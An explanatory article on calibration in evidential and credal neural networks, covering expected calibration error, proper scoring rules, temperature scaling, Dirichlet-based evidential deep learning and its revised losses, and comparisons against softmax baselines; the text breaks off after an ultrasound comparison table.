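# Evidential and Credal Neural Networks: What They Do for Calibration, and Where the Gains Stop

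## Calibration and the two kinds of second-order prediction

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed set. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw scores, called logits and written $z_1,\dots,z_K$, into positive numbers that sum to one: $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a photograph of an animal, the probabilities might be 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Most classifiers output only this list of probabilities, called a probability vector.

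Evidential and credal networks make second-order predictions, which are predictions about the probability vector itself. An evidential network outputs a distribution over probability vectors, and a credal network outputs a set of them. The distribution should spread out, or the set should grow, where training data is scarce. Researchers who propose these networks often report better calibration as well, but that claim needs separate checking because it concerns ordinary probabilities.

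### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Most later work uses the definition from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Take the class with the highest probability as the prediction $\hat Y$, and that probability as the confidence $\hat P$. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

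Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this equation directly, because a network rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, and a frequency needs many cases. The usual way round is to sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

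$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions and $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$. Suppose a ten-class network labels 100 images, and three bins hold the results.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
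| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The ECE is 0.075, or 7.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the network is overconfident. Merging the three bins into one gives an average confidence of 0.695 and an accuracy of 0.64, so the ECE drops to 0.055. The predictions are the same, but underconfidence at the bottom now cancels some of the overconfidence at the top.

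*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the same cancellation can happen unseen inside any single bin. Narrower bins reduce it, but they hold fewer predictions, so chance alone pulls accuracy away from confidence. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that ECE then comes out too high. Bins of equal width can also end up almost empty, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) notes. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid this problem but give a different ECE. Hoarau (2026) proves in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that for two classes the binned figure converges to the true calibration error as the numbers of samples and bins grow without limit, provided the calibration curve is smooth enough. That doesn't help much with a test set of a few thousand images. When two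 methods differ by half a percentage point of ECE, the number of bins is probably the first thing to check.

A low ECE also does not make a classifier useful. If 30% of patients have a disease, a program that outputs 0.3 for every patient is perfectly calibrated. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a trick that works on any classifier, which is to keep its predicted classes but replace every confidence with the classifier's overall accuracy. This leaves accuracy unchanged and reduces ECE to zero, but removes all information about which predictions are risky.

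Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each event has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. A forecaster who gives each event's exact true probability gets an ECE of at least 1/3 if each distinct forecast forms its own bin, because each bin then holds one event, which either happened or didn't. Wide bins weaken this result, but they also prove that replacing all forecasts with their average never raises ECE, or any other measure they examine, on any sample. In the table above, a network with confidence 0.695 on every image would have had an ECE of 0.055, lower than that of the network whose confidence varied between images.

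For this reason careful papers report a proper scoring rule beside ECE. This is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, so flattening the forecasts does not pay. Two are common. With $q_k$ for the stated probability of class $k$ and $y$ for the class that turned out to be true, they are

$$\text{log loss} = -\log q_y, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(q_k - 1[k=y]\bigr)^2,$$

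each averaged over the test set, with lower values better. (Some papers leave out the division by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.) Log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood, is infinite if the true class ever gets probability zero; the Brier score has an upper limit and so forgives extreme mistakes more easily.

In a two-class problem with balanced classes, a forecaster that always answers 0.5 has a true calibration error of zero. So does one that answers 0.9 or 0.1 and is right about the odds each time. The first has a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, while the second has 0.33 and 0.09. These proper scores differ between the two because they measure discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, as well as calibration. They also help with the other weakness of ECE. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds the Brier score because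 earlier work had found that binning tends to make ECE underestimate miscalibration.

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration metrics should be used only to diagnose what to fix during development, not to judge a classifier's probabilities. That seems right for choosing between two classifiers. Their argument is less decisive when the claim under test is itself about calibration, as it often is for evidential and credal networks. ECE remains relevant there, alongside a proper score to catch a network whose low ECE comes from vaguer probabilities. With more than two classes, the usual ECE uses only the top probability, so the others can be badly wrong without affecting it.

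### Temperature scaling, the cheap remedy

Much miscalibration goes away with a single number. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer trains the network as usual, then picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits 2, 1 and 0, for example, the top probability falls from 0.67 at $T=1$ to 0.51 at $T=2$. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

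Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on image and text classifiers, measuring ECE with 15 bins. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. For a DenseNet on the much larger ImageNet, it fell from 6.28% to 1.99%. Finding $T$ took a fraction of a second. None of the more elaborate corrections did better overall on the image tasks, and the most flexible one, which fits a matrix of parameters, made ECE worse on CIFAR-100.

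Their finding that newer networks are overconfident does not extend to several recent image models, which Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found to be underconfident on ordinary test images. Their remedy, temperature scaling, can also correct underconfidence, and it reduced the ECE of one of these models, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, however, scaling raised the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by 0.034, since a temperature that suits clean images may not suit corrupted ones.

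Any new method that promises calibration should be compared with temperature scaling. If an evidential network has a lower ECE than an unscaled softmax network, fitting a single temperature to the softmax network might have brought as much gain. Minderer and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about comparing model families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, noting that temperature scaling removes a general tendency to over- or underconfidence that can hide other trends. A fair comparison scales both networks using the same held-out data.

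### A fair coin and a coin never tossed

Calibration concerns whether a probability is right on average, while second-order predictions express uncertainty about the probability itself. For example, one coin has come up heads in half of many thousands of tosses, and another is new, from an unfamiliar mint, and has never been tossed. A sensible person might give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of either coin.

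The uncertainty about the well-tested coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and more tosses would not remove it. The untossed coin has the same randomness, but it also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge (here, of the coin's bias) and which more tosses would reduce. In a classifier, a blurred photograph that could equally be a 1 or a 7 gives aleatoric uncertainty, and a photograph unlike anything in the training data gives epistemic uncertainty. The boundary between the two depends on the model's inputs. Heiss and colleagues give the example of using price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month, where the outcome looks very random until location is added.

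The distinction affects predictions about repeated tosses, but not about a single toss. Halpern, in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, repeats an argument by the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If heads has probability 1/2 and tosses are independent, then a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. Betting on that range is reasonable for the well-tested coin but would be reckless for the untossed one. If we treat every bias of the untossed coin as equally likely, then every count of heads from zero to a million is equally likely, and the chance of landing in that range is about 0.004.

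A single probability vector cannot represent this difference. Both coins give $(0.5, 0.5)$, so any score computed from the vector, such as the highest probability or the entropy, is the same for both. Distinguishing them requires an additional output.

### Distributions and sets on a triangle

With three classes, every probability vector is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, and the centre is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. An ordinary classifier outputs one point for each input.

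An evidential classifier covers the triangle with a density, usually a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameters are positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, and the density at a vector $p$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$. With $S=\sum_k \alpha_k$, the mean and variance of the probability of class $k$ are

$$m_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{Var}(p_k) = \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{S+1}.$$

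The ratios between the parameters determine the mean of the density, and their total determines how tightly it is concentrated around that mean. With parameters $(1,1,1)$, the density is flat over the whole triangle. With $(100,100,100)$, it is concentrated in a small spot at the centre. Both have the mean $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$, but the standard deviation of each class probability is 0.24 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The flat density corresponds to the untossed coin and the concentrated one to the well-tested coin. For two classes, the Dirichlet reduces to the beta distribution, whose parameters *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) treats as pseudocounts, as if each were the number of observations of one outcome. Evidential networks use the same interpretation and output the pseudocounts in one pass. Training them to do this is hard because training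 images aren't labelled with Dirichlet distributions, and the loss functions that try to work around this have been contested.

A credal network predicts a credal set, which is a convex set of probability vectors (the straight line between any two members stays inside), all treated as plausible and none weighted above another. Halpern's example is a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The credal set contains every vector with 0.3 for red, $a$ for blue and $0.7-a$ for yellow, where $a$ ranges from 0 to 0.7. On the triangle of all possible probability vectors, this set is a line segment parallel to the side opposite the red corner. The set would be the whole triangle if we knew nothing about the probabilities, and a single point if we knew them exactly.

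Whether sets are needed depends on whether a uniform distribution fairly represents ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that it does. Suppose someone knows only that the side length of a cube lies between two limits. A uniform distribution over the side length gives a non-uniform distribution over the volume, which makes the person seem to know more about the volume than they do. A set of possible lengths becomes a set of possible volumes without adding information. However, a set has no weights for averaging, so it has no built-in best guess.

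The simplest credal sets to compute with are box credal sets, which give each class a lower bound $L_k$ and an upper bound $U_k$:

$$\mathcal K = \Bigl\{p : L_k \le p_k \le U_k \text{ for all } k,\ \sum_k p_k = 1\Bigr\}.$$

On the triangle each pair of bounds is a strip, and the set is where the strips overlap, a polygon with at most six sides. Not every choice of bounds leaves anything in the overlap. With $0 \le L_k \le U_k \le 1$ for each class, the set is non-empty exactly when

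$$\sum_k L_k \;\le\; 1 \;\le\; \sum_k U_k.$$

A set of class intervals contains a probability vector only if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. Lower bounds of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 1.1, so no probability vector can satisfy them. If the condition holds, raising every class steadily from its lower bound to its upper bound takes the total from at most 1 to at least 1. The total must equal 1 at some point along the way, and that point is in the set. Bounds that meet this condition can still include values that no vector in the set reaches. With lower bounds $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3)$ and upper bounds $(0.9, 0.4, 0.5)$, the first class can never exceed 0.5, because the other two take up at least 0.5 between them. A network that outputs intervals therefore has to build the condition into its last layer or repair the bounds afterwards.

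### The baselines and their uncertainty scores

Evidential and credal networks compete with a few established methods. The plain softmax network needs the least computation and outputs one probability vector. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior. Since nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, practitioners approximate it, draw several weight settings, and run the input through each. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from an ordinary network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and in this method the developer leaves it on at prediction time and makes several passes. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, often five, trained from different random starts. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

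Apart from the plain softmax network, each of these produces a handful of vectors $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for each input, so they are second-order predictors as well. The average $\tilde p$ serves as the prediction. For epistemic uncertainty the standard score is mutual information, the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members:

$$\text{MI} = H(\tilde p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

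Entropy is zero when a prediction is fully certain and highest when it spreads probability evenly across the classes. Heiss and colleagues compare the members to doctors. If every doctor finds the case too unclear to diagnose, each member's entropy is high, the entropy of their average is also high, and mutual information is zero. If the doctors give confident but contradictory diagnoses, the average is just as even, but each member's entropy is near zero, so mutual information is high.

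The usual score for a credal set is the entropy difference, which is the highest entropy of any vector in the set minus the lowest. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both scores to the same networks by using the smallest and largest probability that any ensemble member gives each class as the bounds of a box. The box is never empty, because it contains every member's prediction. For an ensemble of two members and two classes, the formulas give these values in bits.

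| Members' probability of heads | Mutual information | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.0 and 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table rows for the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.5 to 0.9 have the same width, but the entropy difference is more than four times as large for the second. The entropy difference also reaches its maximum when the interval runs from 0.5 to 1, although the full interval from 0 to 1 allows more probabilities. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, which is serious because so many credal papers use this score.

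None of the baselines is calibrated by construction. A Bayesian network would be if its prior assumptions were correct, but they rarely are, and an ensemble's spread depends on training choices that developers make for other reasons. The common fix is to average the members' predictions and then apply temperature scaling. Heiss and colleagues object that a single temperature can only raise or lower all uncertainty together. Their method, JUCAL, uses held-out data to fit one temperature shared by all members and a second number that stretches or shrinks the members' disagreement around their mean. On SetFit, a three-class text task, a five-member ensemble had a log loss of 0.547. Scaling after averaging reduced it to 0.543, and JUCAL reduced it to 0.497. A second-order method that beats an unscaled ensemble may therefore still do worse than a well-calibrated one.

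### Testing uncertainty without seeing the truth

Labels give the correct class but not how much epistemic uncertainty the network should have had, so researchers test the uncertainty scores on tasks where a good score should help.

One test is selective prediction, in which the network gives no answer on the inputs with the highest uncertainty and the tester measures accuracy on the rest. If the uncertainty score is informative, accuracy rises as the network leaves out more inputs, and the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction left out summarizes the result. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mixes familiar inputs, such as CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, with foreign ones, such as SVHN pictures of house numbers, and checks whether the foreign ones get higher uncertainty. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random foreign input gets higher uncertainty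 than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Wang and colleagues ran both tests with six kinds of predictor, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and kept the networks fixed while changing only the representation and the score. In selective prediction on CIFAR-10, the choice made little difference, with average areas from 0.976 to 0.982. In OOD detection against SVHN, the average AUROC was 0.766 for mutual information, 0.780 for the entropy difference, and 0.830 for the generalized Hartley measure, another credal score. Changing the formula therefore moved the result by more than six points with the same networks, so it is easy to credit the wrong one when a paper introduces a new network and a new score together. Neither sets nor distributions did better throughout. The entropy difference ranked last of six scores in all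 four main selective prediction comparisons and in two of the four for OOD detection. The generalized Hartley measure did best in OOD detection, but it requires a calculation over every subset of classes, which is infeasible with hundreds of classes.

Both tests depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten changes neither the AUROC nor the accuracy curve, so a network can do very well on both tests and still overstate its uncertainty tenfold. Ranking is also largely separate from calibration. In the SetFit experiment, scaling after averaging improved log loss a little but left the area under the rejection curve unchanged to four decimals, at 0.8915. Selective prediction has a further problem as a test of epistemic uncertainty. Many mistakes occur on inherently ambiguous inputs, so a score that mixed in aleatoric uncertainty might well do better.

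### ECE needs a single vector

ECE compares one confidence with one frequency. A density or a region on the triangle has no single confidence, so computing ECE for a second-order prediction means first reducing it to a single probability vector. The natural choice is the mean for a Dirichlet and the average for an ensemble. A credal set has no agreed centre, so its users have to choose a rule, and their choice can change ECE a lot. Suppose a credal network gives heads an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 on a thousand inputs, and 700 of them come up heads. Using the midpoint as the confidence gives an ECE of zero, while using the upper bound gives 0.2.

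Reducing the Dirichlet to its mean also discards the amount of evidence behind the prediction. Dirichlet parameters of $(7,3)$ and $(700,300)$ have the same mean, so ECE does not distinguish them, though the first amounts to ten observations and the second to a thousand. Hoarau criticizes classical calibration in general because it measures the mean prediction but not the stated epistemic uncertainty, and researchers have begun to design tests for the whole output. A lower ECE for an evidential network shows only that its mean vectors are better calibrated. A softmax network could have output the same vectors, so the improvement may come from the loss function or the training rather than the Dirichlet.

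## The evidential classifier of 2018 and its revisions

Most evidential classifiers are based on evidential deep learning (EDL), which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) proposed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. EDL changes the output layer and the loss of an ordinary classifier. The new output layer produces the Dirichlet distribution, but the loss seems to cause most of the effects on calibration.

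### From evidence to a Dirichlet

An evidential network replaces the softmax with a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The output for class $k$ is the evidence $e_k$, which Sensoy and colleagues interpret as the amount of support for that class. Adding one to each value gives the Dirichlet parameters:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

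The mean $\hat p$ is the prediction and $u$ is the vacuity. With no evidence, the Dirichlet is flat and the vacuity is 1. The scheme comes from subjective logic, a formalism that divides one unit of belief between the classes and "I do not know". Class $k$ receives $e_k/S$, and the vacuity is the remainder. With three classes, the formulas give these results.

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Mean prediction | Vacuity |
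|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 1) | (0.833, 0.083, 0.083) | 0.250 |
| (90, 0, 0) | (91, 1, 1) | (0.978, 0.011, 0.011) | 0.032 |
| (30, 30, 0) | (31, 31, 1) | (0.492, 0.492, 0.016) | 0.048 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 |

Evidence of (30, 30, 0) supports two classes strongly and equally, so the vacuity is low even though the top probability is below one half. When all the evidence favours one class, however, vacuity provides almost no information beyond the top probability, because $1-\hat p_1 = u(K-1)/K$ and the top probability therefore determines the vacuity.

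### A squared error, a variance and a penalty

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. Two used logarithms, and in their trials these produced excessively high belief and less stable results. They chose the third, the expected squared distance between the label and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it works out as

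$$\mathcal L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}.$$

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, which is the Brier score without the division by $K$. The second is the total variance of the Dirichlet. More evidence for the right class reduces both. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.064 for evidence (9, 0, 0) and 0.001 for (90, 0, 0).

This loss alone can leave evidence for wrong classes in place. A network might learn that a large circle is evidence for the digit zero, and then meet a few sixes with the same circle. If such sixes are rare, reducing the evidence for zero costs more on the zeros than it saves on the sixes. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

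$$\lambda_t\,\text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr], \qquad \lambda_t = \min(1, t/10),$$

where $t$ counts passes through the training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The vector $\tilde\alpha$ equals $\alpha$ except that the true class's parameter is reset to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. It starts small because a full penalty at the outset could push misclassified images to the flat Dirichlet before the network had learned to classify them.

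The penalty is severe on ambiguous images. For evidence (30, 30, 0) with the first class correct, the squared error and variance add up to 0.51, while the penalty at full strength is 4.30. Suppose that certain photographs show a cat half the time, a dog half the time, and never a fox. The right prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and with enough such photographs the network should have plenty of evidence for both animals. But whichever animal the label names, the loss penalizes evidence for the other. If the network assigns cat and dog equal evidence, the average loss is lowest at about 0.25 each. The prediction is then (0.36, 0.36, 0.29), and the vacuity is 0.86, so aleatoric uncertainty appears as ignorance.

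In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) raise the separate objection that such losses do not make the Dirichlet's spread a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### What the 2018 experiments measured

Sensoy and colleagues trained an evidential version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They compared it with a softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian networks. The evidential network classified 99.3% of the digits correctly, against 99.4% for softmax and 99.3% for the ensemble. On the five CIFAR-10 classes it reached 83%, against 76% for softmax, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. Sensoy and colleagues counted a prediction with zero evidence as an error.

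The foreign inputs were pictures of letters and the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training. On these, the evidential network's predictions had higher entropy than those of every other method, which is desirable when no available class is right. The evidential network also did well on images altered to fool the classifier. Dropout kept the highest accuracy on the altered digits, but it was overconfident when wrong, while the evidential network's wrong predictions had high entropy.

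These experiments did not measure calibration, since the paper reports no ECE, log loss or Brier score on test data. The closest result is a plot in which accuracy rises to 100% as the network rejects more of its high-vacuity predictions, which tests how well vacuity ranks predictions. A network that is underconfident about everything could also produce high entropy on foreign images, since flattening every prediction raises entropy without changing accuracy. For a fair comparison, Sensoy and colleagues computed entropy from the mean prediction for all methods, so the advantage on foreign inputs lies in the mean predictions alone.

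### The evidence needed for confidence

The added ones have a large effect when there are many classes. With evidence $e$ for one class and none for the rest, the top probability is

$$\hat p_1 = \frac{e+1}{e+K}, \qquad\text{so a confidence of } c \text{ needs}\qquad e = \frac{cK-1}{1-c}.$$

| Classes | Evidence needed for confidence 0.9 | Confidence with evidence 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.978 |
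| 10 | 80 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 890 | 0.479 |
| 1,000 | 8,990 | 0.083 |

If the other classes have no evidence, evidence of 90 for one class gives a confidence of 98% with three classes but only 8% with 1,000. To reach 90% confidence with 1,000 classes, the network's raw output for the class must be 8,990 if ReLU converts it to evidence, but only 9.1 if an exponential does.

A penalty on evidence can therefore make a network underconfident. With 1,000 classes, the first unit of evidence raises the top probability only from 0.001 to 0.002, so even a mild penalty can outweigh the benefit. The 2018 penalty does not apply to evidence for the true class, but the network uses the same features for many images. When two similar images belong to different classes, evidence that is right for one is wrong for the other, and the network has to reduce it for both.

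Some implementations penalize the evidence for the true class as well. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this version in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, together with one of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues rejected. The effect can be worked out exactly. Write $D(e)=\psi(K+e)-\psi(1+e)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For an image with evidence $e$ for its true class and none elsewhere, the loss with penalty weight $\lambda$ is

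$$\mathcal L(e) = D(e) + \lambda\left[\log\frac{\Gamma(K+e)}{\Gamma(K)\,\Gamma(1+e)} - e\,D(e)\right], \qquad \mathcal L'(e) = (1-\lambda e)\,D'(e).$$

Since $D$ always decreases, the loss is lowest at $e = 1/\lambda$. At full weight, the best evidence for a perfectly clear image is exactly 1, and the mean prediction gives the right class a probability of $2/(K+1)$, or 0.18 with ten classes. For a confidence of 0.9 with 1,000 classes, the weight would have to be about 0.0001. (Song and colleagues also weight the classes, which shifts these values somewhat.)

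The settings in *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, are consistent with this arithmetic. The penalty weight is 1.0 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.01 for ImageNet, which has a thousand.

### Prior and posterior networks

Two other families also output a Dirichlet in one pass but learn it differently. In prior networks (Malinin and Gales, 2018, *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*), the developer specifies the target Dirichlets. Familiar images get a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class, and unfamiliar images get a flat one. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from these targets.

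Prior networks in this form need foreign data in training, and nobody has a sample that covers every kind. Developers usually substitute a different real dataset, according to *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023). The choice can matter a lot. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the prior networks had only random noise as foreign data, and the original version classified 27.5% of test images correctly, compared with 83.6% for EDL. Later variants don't need foreign data, and the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) lists several.

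*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduced posterior networks, which need no foreign data. The network compresses each image to a short vector. For each class, a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that models a probability density, estimates how densely the training images of that class fill the region around the vector. Multiplying this density by the number of training images in the class gives a pseudocount, which serves as evidence. The evidence therefore depends on an actual count of examples, whereas EDL's loss does not tie evidence to such a count. An image far from all training data should land where every density is low, so its Dirichlet should be nearly flat, but this still relies on the compression keeping foreign images away from familiar ones.

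### Revising the loss

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) address the toss-up problem in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*. Some handwritten 4s look like 9s, but each image has only one label, and they argue that EDL penalizes evidence for the plausible alternative too heavily. Their version, I-EDL, multiplies each class's squared error and variance by the trigamma function of its Dirichlet parameter, which comes from the Dirichlet's Fisher information. This weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.11 for a class with evidence 9, so errors count less for classes that already have evidence. I-EDL keeps EDL's original penalty and adds a term that discourages excessive evidence.

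On CIFAR-10, I-EDL raised accuracy from 83.6% to 89.2%. When total evidence was used to separate CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 79.1% to 83.0%. Like AUROC, this area depends only on the order of the scores. The baselines were dropout, EDL, two prior networks and a posterior network. Deng and colleagues left out calibration methods such as temperature scaling, arguing that they cannot separate types of uncertainty. That is a fair reason in a comparison of uncertainty types, but the omission means these results cannot support a claim about calibration.

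R-EDL, which Chen, Gao and Xu proposed in 2024, replaces the 1 added to the evidence with a tunable constant $w$, so that $\alpha_k = e_k + w$. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) note in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that R-EDL also drops the variance term, and that a follow-up, Re-EDL, argues for leaving out the penalty too. The evidence needed for a given confidence is proportional to $w$. With $w=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a confidence of 0.9 needs evidence of 899 rather than 8,990, so a smaller $w$ should relieve underconfidence. However, *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the original value of 1 minimizes a bound on generalization error, though the value that minimizes this bound need not be the one that calibrates best.

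If $w$ is zero and the evidence is the exponential of the logit, the mean prediction is exactly the softmax. Hayta and colleagues use this to treat the softmax classifier as a special case of a simplified evidential classifier. They also prove that EDL's loss approaches an ordinary loss on the mean prediction as evidence grows, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(S+1)$. On a spoken-command recognition task, the simpler losses gave accuracy and selective prediction comparable to the original. So when a network has plenty of evidence, the expectation over the Dirichlet changes little, and any remaining difference from softmax training must come mainly from the penalty and the output function.

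### Calibration against unscaled softmax

Liu and Zhuang (2026) report ECE and log loss for several of these methods in *H²EDL*, which adapts EDL to classes arranged in a tree, such as aircraft grouped by manufacturer, family and variant. Their network outputs a separate Dirichlet for each branching decision and multiplies the mean probabilities along the path. Each decision has its own vacuity, so vacuity can be low for the manufacturer and high for the variant. Splitting the decision also reduces the evidence needed, since a choice among three variants needs far less than one among 100.

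Liu and Zhuang trained all methods from the same pretrained network on 100 aircraft variants and on 40 kinds of skin lesion, with three random starts each. The baselines included a softmax network, a hierarchical softmax with the same tree, and HENN, an evidential network that also assigns evidence to predefined groups of classes. They did not apply temperature scaling to any of the baselines.

| Network | Aircraft ECE | Aircraft log loss | Skin ECE | Skin log loss |
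|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 19.5% | 2.00 | 31.4% | 2.48 |
| Hierarchical softmax | 21.0% | 2.09 | 31.7% | 2.58 |
| EDL | 10.1% | 2.36 | 14.9% | 2.17 |
| HENN | 8.6% | 1.95 | 18.1% | 1.99 |
| I-EDL, retuned | 45.6% | 3.16 | 32.8% | 2.36 |
| H²EDL | 8.8% | 1.95 | 16.4% | 1.80 |

Evidential training seems to be responsible for the improvement in calibration, since plain EDL roughly halves the ECE of softmax on both tasks, while the hierarchical softmax is no better calibrated than the flat one. But plain EDL is less accurate than softmax on both tasks, and its log loss is worse on the aircraft task. Liu and Zhuang warn that a network can obtain a low ECE by never becoming confident. H²EDL does better on log loss, although its lead over softmax on the aircraft task is only 0.05.

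I-EDL shows that a network can rank classes well and still be badly calibrated. With 100 classes, its published setting drove all evidence to zero, and its balanced accuracy was 16.9%. After Liu and Zhuang retuned it, its balanced accuracy on the aircraft was 54.9%, among the best, but its ECE was 45.6%. The retuned network is almost certainly underconfident, because overconfidence could produce an ECE that high only if the network were practically certain of every answer. An average confidence near 9% would explain the ECE. With 100 classes, that confidence corresponds to evidence of about 9, whereas 90% confidence would require evidence of 890.

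Longer training widened H²EDL's advantage. Doubling training to 200 passes raised softmax's ECE on the aircraft dataset from 19.5% to 24.1%, while H²EDL's stayed at about 9%. This stability is useful for a developer who cannot calibrate the model after training. But temperature scaling corrects growing overconfidence, and Liu and Zhuang concede that a constant rescaling could match their average improvement.

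They put more weight on the pattern across the tree. H²EDL and softmax were about equally well calibrated at the manufacturer level but differed at the variant level. They argue that a single temperature would affect all levels alike. This step seems unconvincing, because a temperature can also act unevenly.

If a softmax network splits its probability only among variants from one manufacturer, changing the temperature shifts probability among those variants and barely changes the manufacturer's total. A temperature-scaled softmax network might therefore show much the same pattern.

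### Calibration after scaling both networks

Song and colleagues ran the comparison that Liu and Zhuang did not. They trained the same small network with a softmax loss and with an evidential loss on two ultrasound image datasets with ten classes each, using ten random starts. They then fitted a temperature to each trained network on held-out images.

| Images | Training | ECE before scaling | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
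|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five organ groups | Softmax | 7.8% | 3.1% | 0.455 | 0.376 |
| Five organ groups | Evidential | 5.7% | 4.4% | 0.457 | 0.443 |
| Three organ groups | Softmax | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.121 | 0.087 |
| Three organ groups | Evidential | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.137 | 0.109 |

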